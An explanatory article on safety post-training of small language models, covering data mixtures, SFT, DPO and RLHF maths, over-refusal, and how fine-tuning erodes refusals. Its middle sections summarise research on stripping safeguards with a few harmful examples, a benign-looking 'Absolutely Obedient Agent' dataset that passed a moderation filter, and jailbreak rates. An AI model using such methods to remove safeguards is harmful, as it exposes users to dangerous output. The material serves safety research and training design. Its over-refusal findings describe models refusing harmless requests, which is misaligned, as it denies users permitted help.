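# Safety post-training of small language models, and how well it survives further fine-tuning

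## What safety post-training is and what further fine-tuning changes

Safety post-training is the stage where a developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It follows pretraining, the much longer stage in which the model learns language and general knowledge. Small models, which run on one graphics card, a laptop or even a phone, are often trained again after safety post-training. Developers release these models so that other people can fine-tune them, meaning train them further on their own data, and this can weaken the refusals even when the data are harmless.

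### Pretraining and post-training

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. Nothing in that objective concerns safety. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, points out that predicting how a web page continues is a different task from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. A pretrained model given a question may answer it, or it may produce five more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

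Post-training is the training a developer does after pretraining. It uses far less data than pretraining but changes behaviour a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues used example answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers to about 33,000. Human raters preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Three methods do most of this work, for safety as for everything else:

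- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For safety, the examples include harmful requests with a refusal as the answer.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to score them.
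- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training shifts its weights towards the answers that score well.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual safety approach as SFT combined with preference methods such as the other two. Microsoft's Phi-4 family of small models uses all three, according to a model card that NVIDIA hosts.

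Safety post-training does not delete what a model learned in pretraining. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model acquires representations of harmful content during pretraining, and post-training then connects them to a refusal where they might otherwise have led to an answer. Whether or not this account is correct, a model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime may still be able to explain it.

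### Small models and open release

A small language model has roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters, though there is no agreed boundary. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) notes published upper limits of about 5 to 10 billion, as well as definitions that require only that a model run at a practical speed on consumer or portable hardware. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025), which compares processors for running these models, covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. The hardware a model needs matters more than its exact parameter count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that individual users can affordably fine-tune small models on ordinary desktop graphics cards, whereas large models need a datacentre.

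They also need the weights, which the developers of many small models publish. Anyone can then download the file, run the model and train it further. Developers want this. In the card for Phi-4-mini, a model of 3.8 billion parameters, Microsoft encourages people to fine-tune it for their own uses. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in its March 2026 report. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the figure at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Not all of these start from small models. But the leading models of 1 to 9 billion parameters typically get about four times the downloads of those above 100 billion, so small models are a large part of what people have available.

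A separate Hugging Face breakdown of 134,553 Qwen derivatives lists 28,908 fine-tuned models and 94,320 adapters. These labels roughly correspond to two training methods. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all the model's weights and produces a complete new model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. The adapter is the file that holds these matrices.

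LoRA stores the correction to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, its correction is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The original file on disk doesn't change, but the model uses the corrected values when it responds to users.

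### One request, three models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a request for instructions for robbing a bank to show what can go wrong.

A model that has only been pretrained might continue a harmful request with a list of steps, the opening of a crime story, or a refusal. In a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, while the version with safety training gave none. Pretrained models do sometimes refuse. The blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that they refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models, and that both refused about 3% of harmless requests. So safety training can work by making an existing tendency to refuse much more reliable.

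Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model that has been through post-training, answers the bank-robbery request with "I can't fulfill that request."

Cao and colleagues made the fine-tuned copy by training this model with LoRA for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The copy's answer to the same request begins "1. Plan the heist: Research the bank's security measures". They also trained a second copy for the same amount on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and that copy still refuses. Neither dataset contains anything suggesting that robbing banks is acceptable, and someone choosing between them for an ordinary purpose would have had no obvious reason to think one riskier.

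Safety training holds up if the refusals that the developer trained into a model remain after someone else fine-tunes it. It held up in the copy fine-tuned on mathematics but not in the copy fine-tuned on everyday instructions. A single request is weak evidence, but the same study also tested a larger set of harmful requests, and 84 of its 138 fine-tuned models had compliance rates at least ten percentage points higher than their originals.

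### How researchers count refusals

A refusal is an answer that declines to give the requested help, whether or not it uses a stock phrase. When Cao and colleagues asked the Alpaca copy how to culture antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, its answer began by saying this "is not recommended", which counted as a refusal. They used separate labels for deflection, meaning a lecture or a safe alternative that leaves out the requested help, and for incoherent text. The incoherent label is useful because a model can be too damaged to give any coherent answer, including a harmful one.

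The most common safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer instead of a refusal. A lower rate means a safer model. The name is slightly misleading because researchers also use it when nobody is attacking the model. Guo and colleagues, for example, apply it to models they fine-tuned on harmless data. Other papers call roughly the same quantity the harmfulness rate or harmful compliance.

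Because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, most studies use a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful or a refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a usage policy, the harmful request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it rate the answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. A study that also counted 4s would report a higher rate for the same model. Cao and colleagues used two judges from different model families, which agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA training and 93.3% after full-parameter training, but no human checked the labels. For these reasons, the change in a model's rate after fine-tuning within one study is more informative than a comparison of rates between studies.

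A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything, which would make it useless. The rate therefore means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Test sets such as OR-Bench-Hard measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful.

### Three questions about safety

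People who ask whether a small model is safe may mean any of three things.

"Safe" may mean safe at release, meaning that the model refuses harmful requests when its weights are as the developer published them. These requests include jailbreaks, which users word to get past the refusals without changing the model.

People who call a model safe may mean that it stays safe after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data by someone who doesn't intend to weaken the safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023) imagine a person who turns a safety-trained model into a tutor for high-school students, trusting the original safety training and taking no further precautions. If the fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, the person may not find out until it gives a student a harmful answer.

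Or they may mean that the model resists someone who wants to remove the safeguards, which is much harder to achieve. The same paper reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. An attacker with an open model has the weights, so they can train it as often as they like without going through a service or showing the data to anyone.

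Benign and deliberate weakening of a model's safety training can look alike, because the purpose isn't always clear from the training data. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no toxic content that trained a model to take on the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, and the resulting models fulfilled most of the harmful requests in the test. They also raise the possibility of an attacker who searches for ordinary, harmless datasets that happen to do the most damage. That attacker's data would be indistinguishable from a hobbyist's, and only the intent would differ.

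Which protections are practical depends on the intent of the person fine-tuning the model. Someone acting in good faith can use a gentler training recipe, mix refusals into their data, test the result and repair it, but someone trying to remove the safeguards will skip those steps. A method can therefore work well against accidental loss and fail against sabotage, and that failure is not a reason to dismiss it. A method that resists sabotage in tests may also fail to prevent accidental loss. A model that withstood every attempt to remove its safeguards would survive innocent training too, but a study can only try particular attacks, and success against training on harmful examples does not establish that training on 1,600 everyday instructions will do no damage.

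### What a safety evaluation describes

A safety evaluation applies only to the weights tested, and further fine-tuning changes those weights. A good score at release is not a reliable guide to the score afterwards. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additional safety training with either 256 examples or about 10,000, and both versions then had an attack success rate of 0%. After full-parameter fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7% for the version with less safety data and 59.6% for the version with more. The original model, without the additional safety training, went from 6.2% to 75.4% after the same fine-tuning.

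So the release score did not show a difference that mattered later, and in one of the two comparisons with the original it ranked the models in the wrong order. The score is still correct for the released weights, which many people use unchanged. Some fine-tuning also does no damage, as the GSM8K copy shows. But someone who downloads a model that scored zero at release cannot tell from that score whether their own fine-tuning will do damage.

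Testing somebody else's fine-tuned copy does not fully show how another copy trained the same way will behave, either. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tune three times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The three copies differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 LoRA pairings of model and dataset, the seed alone determined whether compliance rose by at least ten points, the study's threshold for weakened refusal.

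## Choosing the safety examples for a small model

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests has to collect examples before any training starts. The obvious approach is to pair harmful requests with refusals and stop there. A model trained that way does refuse, but it also refuses a great deal that it should answer, so developers combine four kinds of data:

- Harmful requests with refusals, such as a request for a guide to breaking into a house, followed by an answer that declines.
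- Harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. Meta collected these "borderline prompts" for its Llama 3 models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the example of someone asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.
- Preference pairs, which supply the better and worse answers for DPO or for RLHF's reward model.
- Ordinary requests with helpful answers, which keep the model useful for everything else.

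### Who writes the refusals

People can write the safety examples. Meta bought most of its safety data for Llama 3 from vendors who employ human writers, and found errors and inconsistencies in it, especially where the safety policy was subtle. It built AI-assisted tools to check the work and set guidelines for the tone of refusals. Meta also concluded from its experiments that the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity.

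A stronger model can produce safety examples more cheaply. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) drew 2,000 questions at random from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed. GPT-3.5 Turbo also reworded each question as an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. Models trained on only the question versions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instruction versions or on an even mixture of the two.

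The model can also write its own refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) steered Alibaba's Qwen3-8B towards refusing a large set of manipulative political prompts, and a second model checked each result. On the first attempt, 8,009 prompts, about a fifth of the total, produced no acceptable refusal. These prompts may be the most important ones to train on, though many developers would drop them. Retrying with progressively stronger steering left only 79 failures.

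### Preference pairs and their shortcuts

Several public datasets supply ready-made pairs. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes where their answers came from. Most answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" set, came from one 52-billion-parameter model. BeaverTails has several answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, and PKU-SafeRLHF has answers from Alpaca-derived models of three sizes. Human annotators or an automated judge then compare the answers to each prompt.

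In preference data, the preferred answer is only the better of two, so it may not be a good refusal. Bianchi and colleagues quote an HH-RLHF conversation in which a person asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from convenience stores. They also found that MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included HH-RLHF, often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand the question. Anthropic, which released HH-RLHF, warns against training chat models directly on it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, found quality problems and a poor definition of harmlessness. Models trained on the dataset's preferences also showed exaggerated refusals that differed between demographic groups.

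Wang, Chen and colleagues compared different sources of preferred and rejected answers for safety training on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO and the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF each time. Attack success rates were lowest when the small model wrote both answers in each pair and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Some of the worst safety results came from using answers from GPT-4o or another larger model as the preferred ones and the small model's own answers as the rejected ones. The choice made almost no difference on general tests such as school-level science questions.

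They argue that the pairs with GPT-4o were too easy. Training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A model can fit such data by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning when to refuse. The safety test used only 100 prompts per model, but the ordering was consistent across the three model families.

Meta found DPO most effective when the two answers in a pair were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that their numerical representations had almost nothing in common. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but the two may be compatible, since a refusal and a harmful answer can differ completely in content while sharing one writer's style. Neither paper tests this.

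### How many refusals are enough

Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of their safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, then trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures with LoRA. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which is 2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture. Even 2,000 examples did not reduce general ability.

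Over-refusal got worse. LLaMA 7B trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, an over-refusal test with questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspected that their training data lacked examples like these.

Later work suggests why safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that training turns some of the harmless wording in harmful requests into cues to refuse. For example, if every "step-by-step guide" in the training data is a guide to a crime, the model learns to treat the phrase as a reason to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which refusal spreads between prompts that the model processes in similar ways. In its experiments, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10%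 in the early and middle phases of safety training.

López-Ávila and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B only on refusals to political prompts cut its average unsafe-response rate on three broader safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the training also raised its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 2% to 74%.

They then wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and the other harmless. Adding such pairs cut refusals of harmless prompts in a separate test set from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Replacing helpful answers from an existing dataset with Qwen3-8B's own also cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. The evidence covers one model and one topic, and the datasets they compared were not perfectly matched, so the exact sizes of these effects may differ in other settings.

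For these reasons, 500 to 1,000 safety examples is a starting point for a mixture without harmless look-alikes. Bianchi and colleagues also tested direct requests, not jailbreaks, and measured harmfulness by a trained rating model's score rather than by attack success rate.

### The share a smaller model needs

While developing Llama 3, Meta trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data. The 8-billion model needed a higher proportion of safety data to be about as safe as the 70-billion model. Keeping both harmful answers and false refusals low was also harder with the smaller model, because it was worse at telling borderline requests from harmful ones. Meta ended up using different safety mixtures for different model sizes.

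Its paper gives no percentages for the two sizes, and the comparison includes no models as small as 1 or 3 billion parameters. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 and 13 billion parameters but did not study whether the number of examples needed changes with model size.

A small model needs more safety data, which also makes it more likely to over-refuse. Better-written examples may help. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained models to reflect on whether a request is harmful before refusing it. The larger Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models made fewer false refusals, which fits Meta's account. But Llama-2-7B also improved steadily, with no loss of safety, as the share of safety examples with written reflection rose from none to all.

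### Whether small models are harder to make safe

Many small models are easy to misuse. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) put 70 harmful questions to 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. When asked directly, 22 of the models gave harmful answers more than half the time. Across 12 ways of asking, most of them jailbreaks, 61% of the models had an average attack success rate above 40%.

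Across the 59 models, the correlation between parameter count and average attack success rate was 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between smaller and larger models was much wider in the StableLM 2 family than in Qwen3, where it was slight. Direct requests succeeded 75.7% of the time against the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 chat model and 18.6% against the 12-billion one. For Qwen3, the rates were 24.3% at 1.7 billion parameters, 22.9% at 4 billion and 20.0% at 14 billion.

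More capable models did worse on some jailbreaks, because a complicated jailbreak works only if the model can follow it. The weakest models often produced irrelevant text, which counts as harmless but is little evidence of how well their safety training worked.

In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 13 small models with three larger ones and concluded that safety tends to degrade as models shrink. Their detailed results are more mixed. Direct harmful requests succeeded 7.9% of the time on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.8% on the 3-billion version, but jailbreaks succeeded more often on the larger model (50.4%) than on the smaller one (34.3%). TinyLlama and the smallest Llama 3.2 model both have about a billion parameters, yet direct requests succeeded 63.8% of the time on the first and 2.0% on the second. Wang, He and colleagues measured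 21.4% for the same Llama model, using different questions and a different judge model.

A small model's training seems to affect its safety more than its size does. Small models often learn from a larger model's answers, a process called distillation, and those answers may contain nothing about safety. Yi and colleagues found that direct harmful requests succeeded 5.9% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 47.4% of the time on a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Wang, He and colleagues found average attack success rates of 6.7% and 1.6% for two 1.5-billion-parameter models distilled with explicit safety reasoning, compared with 28.9% for a DeepSeek distillation of the same size.

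Preference data can do similar damage. MiniCPM-2B answered 18.6% of direct harmful requests after SFT and 45.7% after an additional DPO stage. Wang, He and colleagues suspect that preference data chosen for general helpfulness weakened the model's refusals. They caution that developers rarely publish their full training recipes, so these comparisons can't isolate a single cause.

Refusal training may also make a small model less capable. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, trained three models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics fell by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The authors attribute the drop to small models' limited capacity, but they tested no larger model, and the smallest of the three lost the least on average. Their refusal training also used only harmful prompts. Bianchi and colleagues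 mixed refusals into 20,000 ordinary examples and saw no such drop, so the lack of ordinary data may explain part of it.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose training the model to reason about safety when a prompt is likely a jailbreak and to answer everything else directly. This cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks against the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 6.9%, compared with 23.3% after plain refusal training. The best source of reasoning examples was a 14-billion-parameter model. The full DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a teacher, perhaps because its reasoning was too complex for the small model to imitate. A 7-billion-parameter teacher sometimes produced harmful answers itself.

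### The language gap

Most safety data are in English. Meta found that safety learned in English does not readily transfer to other languages, and collected separate data for each language that Llama 3 supports. But Wang, He and colleagues report that harmful prompts in less common languages rarely succeed on very small models, mainly because the models don't understand the prompts. The safety gap between languages matters most where a model understands a language well enough to help but was trained on few refusals in it.

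Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, is such a case. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) built prompts from posts on Singaporean forums and trained an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. GPT-4o wrote the refusals with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms. The training set had 25,000 examples, split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts.

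The study compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a preference method that needs only a good or bad label on each answer, rather than pairs of answers. The harmless prompts had one answer each, so they could be used with KTO but not DPO.

| Training | Harmless prompts in the preference data | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.5% | 0.2% |
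| SFT | – | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | No | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | No | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO | Yes | 8.7% | 1.0% |

When Lim and colleagues trained a model using KTO without the harmless prompts, it over-refused even more than the DPO model. The choice of data therefore mattered more here than the choice of method. DPO can also use harmless prompts if each has a worse answer to compare against, and Meta included borderline prompts in its DPO data.

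The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the drop from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of about 83%. Most of the remaining toxic answers may not be cases where the model complied with a harmful prompt. The final model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts, so the refusal check must have counted nearly all the answers that one classifier labelled toxic as refusals. A refusal that repeats an offensive phrase could receive both labels.

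After SFT on 12,500 harmful prompts, the model refused only 1.2% of harmless ones, whereas LLaMA 7B over-refused after training on less than a sixth as many. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The study also has no version trained on English safety data alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement required Singlish data.

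### A worked mixture

Suppose a developer is training a 3-billion-parameter pretrained model to follow instructions and wants it to be safe. The counts below are illustrative.

| SFT data | Illustrative count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests with helpful answers | 18,000 | 90% |
| Harmful requests with refusals | 1,000 | 5% |
| Harmless look-alikes with helpful answers | 1,000 | 5% |

The number of refusals, 1,000, is at the upper end of the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues. Each refused request is paired with a harmless one that resembles it. For example, a request for a guide to breaking into a house is paired with a request for a guide to protecting one from burglars. Half the requests in each group are questions and half are instructions. If a third of the users write in a second language, about a third of each group should be in that language, written by people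 who speak it.

For the preference stage, the developer might prepare 3,000 pairs of answers, again an illustrative number. In 1,000 pairs, the request is harmful and a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer. In another 1,000, the request is harmless but resembles a harmful one, and a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. The remaining 1,000 contain a better and a worse answer to an ordinary request. The model being trained should write both answers in each pair where it can.

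These numbers will probably need to change after the first test. If the model still answers too many harmful requests, the developer can add refusals in the categories where it fails, along with matching look-alikes. Doubling both safety groups to 2,000 would raise their combined share from 10% to about 18%. Meta did something similar across languages, adding harmful and borderline examples in rounds while tracking both error rates.

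The right share of safety data also depends on the starting model. Bianchi and colleagues began with pretrained models, which needed thousands of ordinary examples to learn to follow instructions, while the models Shi and colleagues used could already do so. The second stage of Shi and colleagues' training used 1,500 jailbreak prompts with safety reasoning, 1,000 plainly harmful prompts with refusals and 1,750 ordinary requests, so 59% of the examples were safety data.

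## Training in order with SFT, DPO and RLHF

Developers train the model on the safety examples they have collected in stages, first with SFT and then with DPO or RLHF. Many choose either DPO or RLHF, though Microsoft lists both for Phi-4. Some now finish with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

In the formulas below, x is a request and y is an answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training answers request x with y. π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that the developer saves before the stage begins. Logarithms are natural, so adding 1 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

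### SFT: copying good answers

SFT adjusts the weights to minimise this loss:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, and the sum runs over all its tokens. At each position the model is given the request and the answer so far, and the loss is low if the model assigns a high probability to the actual next token. This is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, but on answers the developer has chosen.

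Suppose the example answer to a request for a burglary guide begins "I can't help with that", and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 as the first token. That token adds 2.30 to the loss, but only 0.22 if training raises its probability to 0.8. The same happens at every later token, so the whole refusal becomes more likely.

The harmful answer never appears in the SFT formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so a more likely refusal leaves less probability for everything else. A burglary guide and a slightly different refusal both count as text that isn't the example, so SFT gives the model no direct information about which answers are bad, or how bad they are.

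The typical failure of SFT in safety training is over-refusal. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on refusals alone. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless Arabic prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. When every example answer is a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by always refusing.

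Mixing in helpful answers fixed much of this. The best mixtures in the study produced models that refused about 90 to 93% of harmful prompts and 14 to 23% of harmless ones, but the right mixture varied by model. With 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals, ALLaM-7B refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and Fanar-9B only 79.0%. All five models had already been post-trained before the study. Compared with those original versions, over-refusal roughly doubled in the Llama model and the two Qwen models, and fell in ALLaM and Fanar.

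### DPO: preferring one answer to another

DPO uses both answers in a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined its loss for one pair as:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The preferred answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference model π₀ is normally the model after SFT. Each logarithm inside the square brackets is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to π₀, and the difference between the two changes is the margin. The loss falls as the margin grows. β controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a smaller β, the margin has to be larger to reduce the loss by the same amount.

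The reference model matters because the two answers rarely start out equally likely. A 200-token harmful answer has a far lower probability than a ten-token refusal because it is longer. Comparing each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model cancels that initial difference.

Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is harmful. Before any training, neither answer's log-probability has changed, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Some training then raises the refusal's log-probability by 2 and lowers the harmful answer's by 3, which makes the refusal about 7 times as likely as it was and the harmful answer about one twentieth as likely. The margin is now 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying it by β gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss falls to 0.474.

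The pair also has less influence on the next update. DPO weights each pair by the sigmoid of its negative scaled margin, and this pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

If the refusal's log-probability had instead changed by −2 and the harmful answer's by −7, the margin would be −2 − (−7) = 5 and the loss would again be 0.474. But the refusal would be about 7 times *less* likely than before training, and the harmful answer about 1,100 times less likely. The probability that both lost would have gone to answers outside the pair. The loss contains no term for those answers, which could be better refusals or different burglary guides.

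In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and found that it can make safety training lower a model's refusal rate. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to every unsafe prompt. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on prompts held back for testing.

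This happened because both answers in the preference pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. Razin and colleagues showed the risk in a simpler experiment, where they trained OLMo-1B to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely.

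This happens because a model scores each token by how closely the token's vector lines up with the model's internal state, and DPO pushes that state along the difference between the two answers' vectors. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, which largely cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated word or one with the opposite meaning.

For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's internal states and used it to filter the data. Training on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but improved refusals less. Human-labeled pairs with answers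 from a varied set of models did not cause the problem.

This complicates the finding by Wang, Chen and colleagues that safety pairs work best when the small model writes both answers, because Razin and colleagues' models also wrote both. The two results are compatible if what matters is that one answer refuses and the other complies. A model that already refuses most requests will seldom produce such a pair in two attempts, so the developer may have to sample many answers to each prompt and discard the prompts that yield only refusals.

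DPO can also damage the wording of refusals. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 human-corrected examples in Hausa, a West African language. After SFT, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO reduced this to 11.0%, but the language quality of its refusals fell from 0.238 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO, because DPO only rewards an answer for being better than another, which gives the model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

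The results could also mean that DPO undid most of what SFT had taught, since the original model, before any Hausa training, refused 9.6% of harmless prompts and scored 0.021 for quality. The results on harmful prompts don't show whether this happened, because every version refused all of them, including the original, which often failed to produce coherent Hausa.

### RLHF: scoring the model's own answers

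RLHF fits its reward model's scores, r(x, y), to preference pairs. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. If the gap is 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(1), or about 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

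The language model then writes answers of its own, and training adjusts its weights to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over answers that the model produces, and it is 0 when the two models behave identically. β sets how heavily training penalizes moving away from the reference.

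This stage needs requests but no example answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 requests for InstructGPT. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much each update can change the model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a setup that gives the reward for the whole answer at its last token but applies the KL penalty at every token. Its experiments mostly set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.05, or to 0.0325 with the largest reward models.

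If training reached the exact maximum, the model's probabilities would be:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a request has only two possible answers. The reference model refuses with probability 0.6 and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the harmful answer, and β is 0.5.

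- Refusal: 0.6 × e² = 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43
- Harmful answer: 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.4
- New probability of refusal: 4.43 / (4.43 + 0.4) ≈ 0.92

About one answer in 12 would therefore still be harmful, even after perfect training with a reward model that scores the answers to this request correctly. Any answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. A smaller β would help here, since the refusal's probability is 0.99997 at β = 0.1 but only 0.80 at β = 1.

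A smaller β also makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful, and these mistakes are the typical source of failure in RLHF. If the reward model wrongly scores the harmful answer higher by the same gap of 1, the probability of refusal falls from 0.6 to 0.17 with β at 0.5, and to almost zero with β at 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues write that one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

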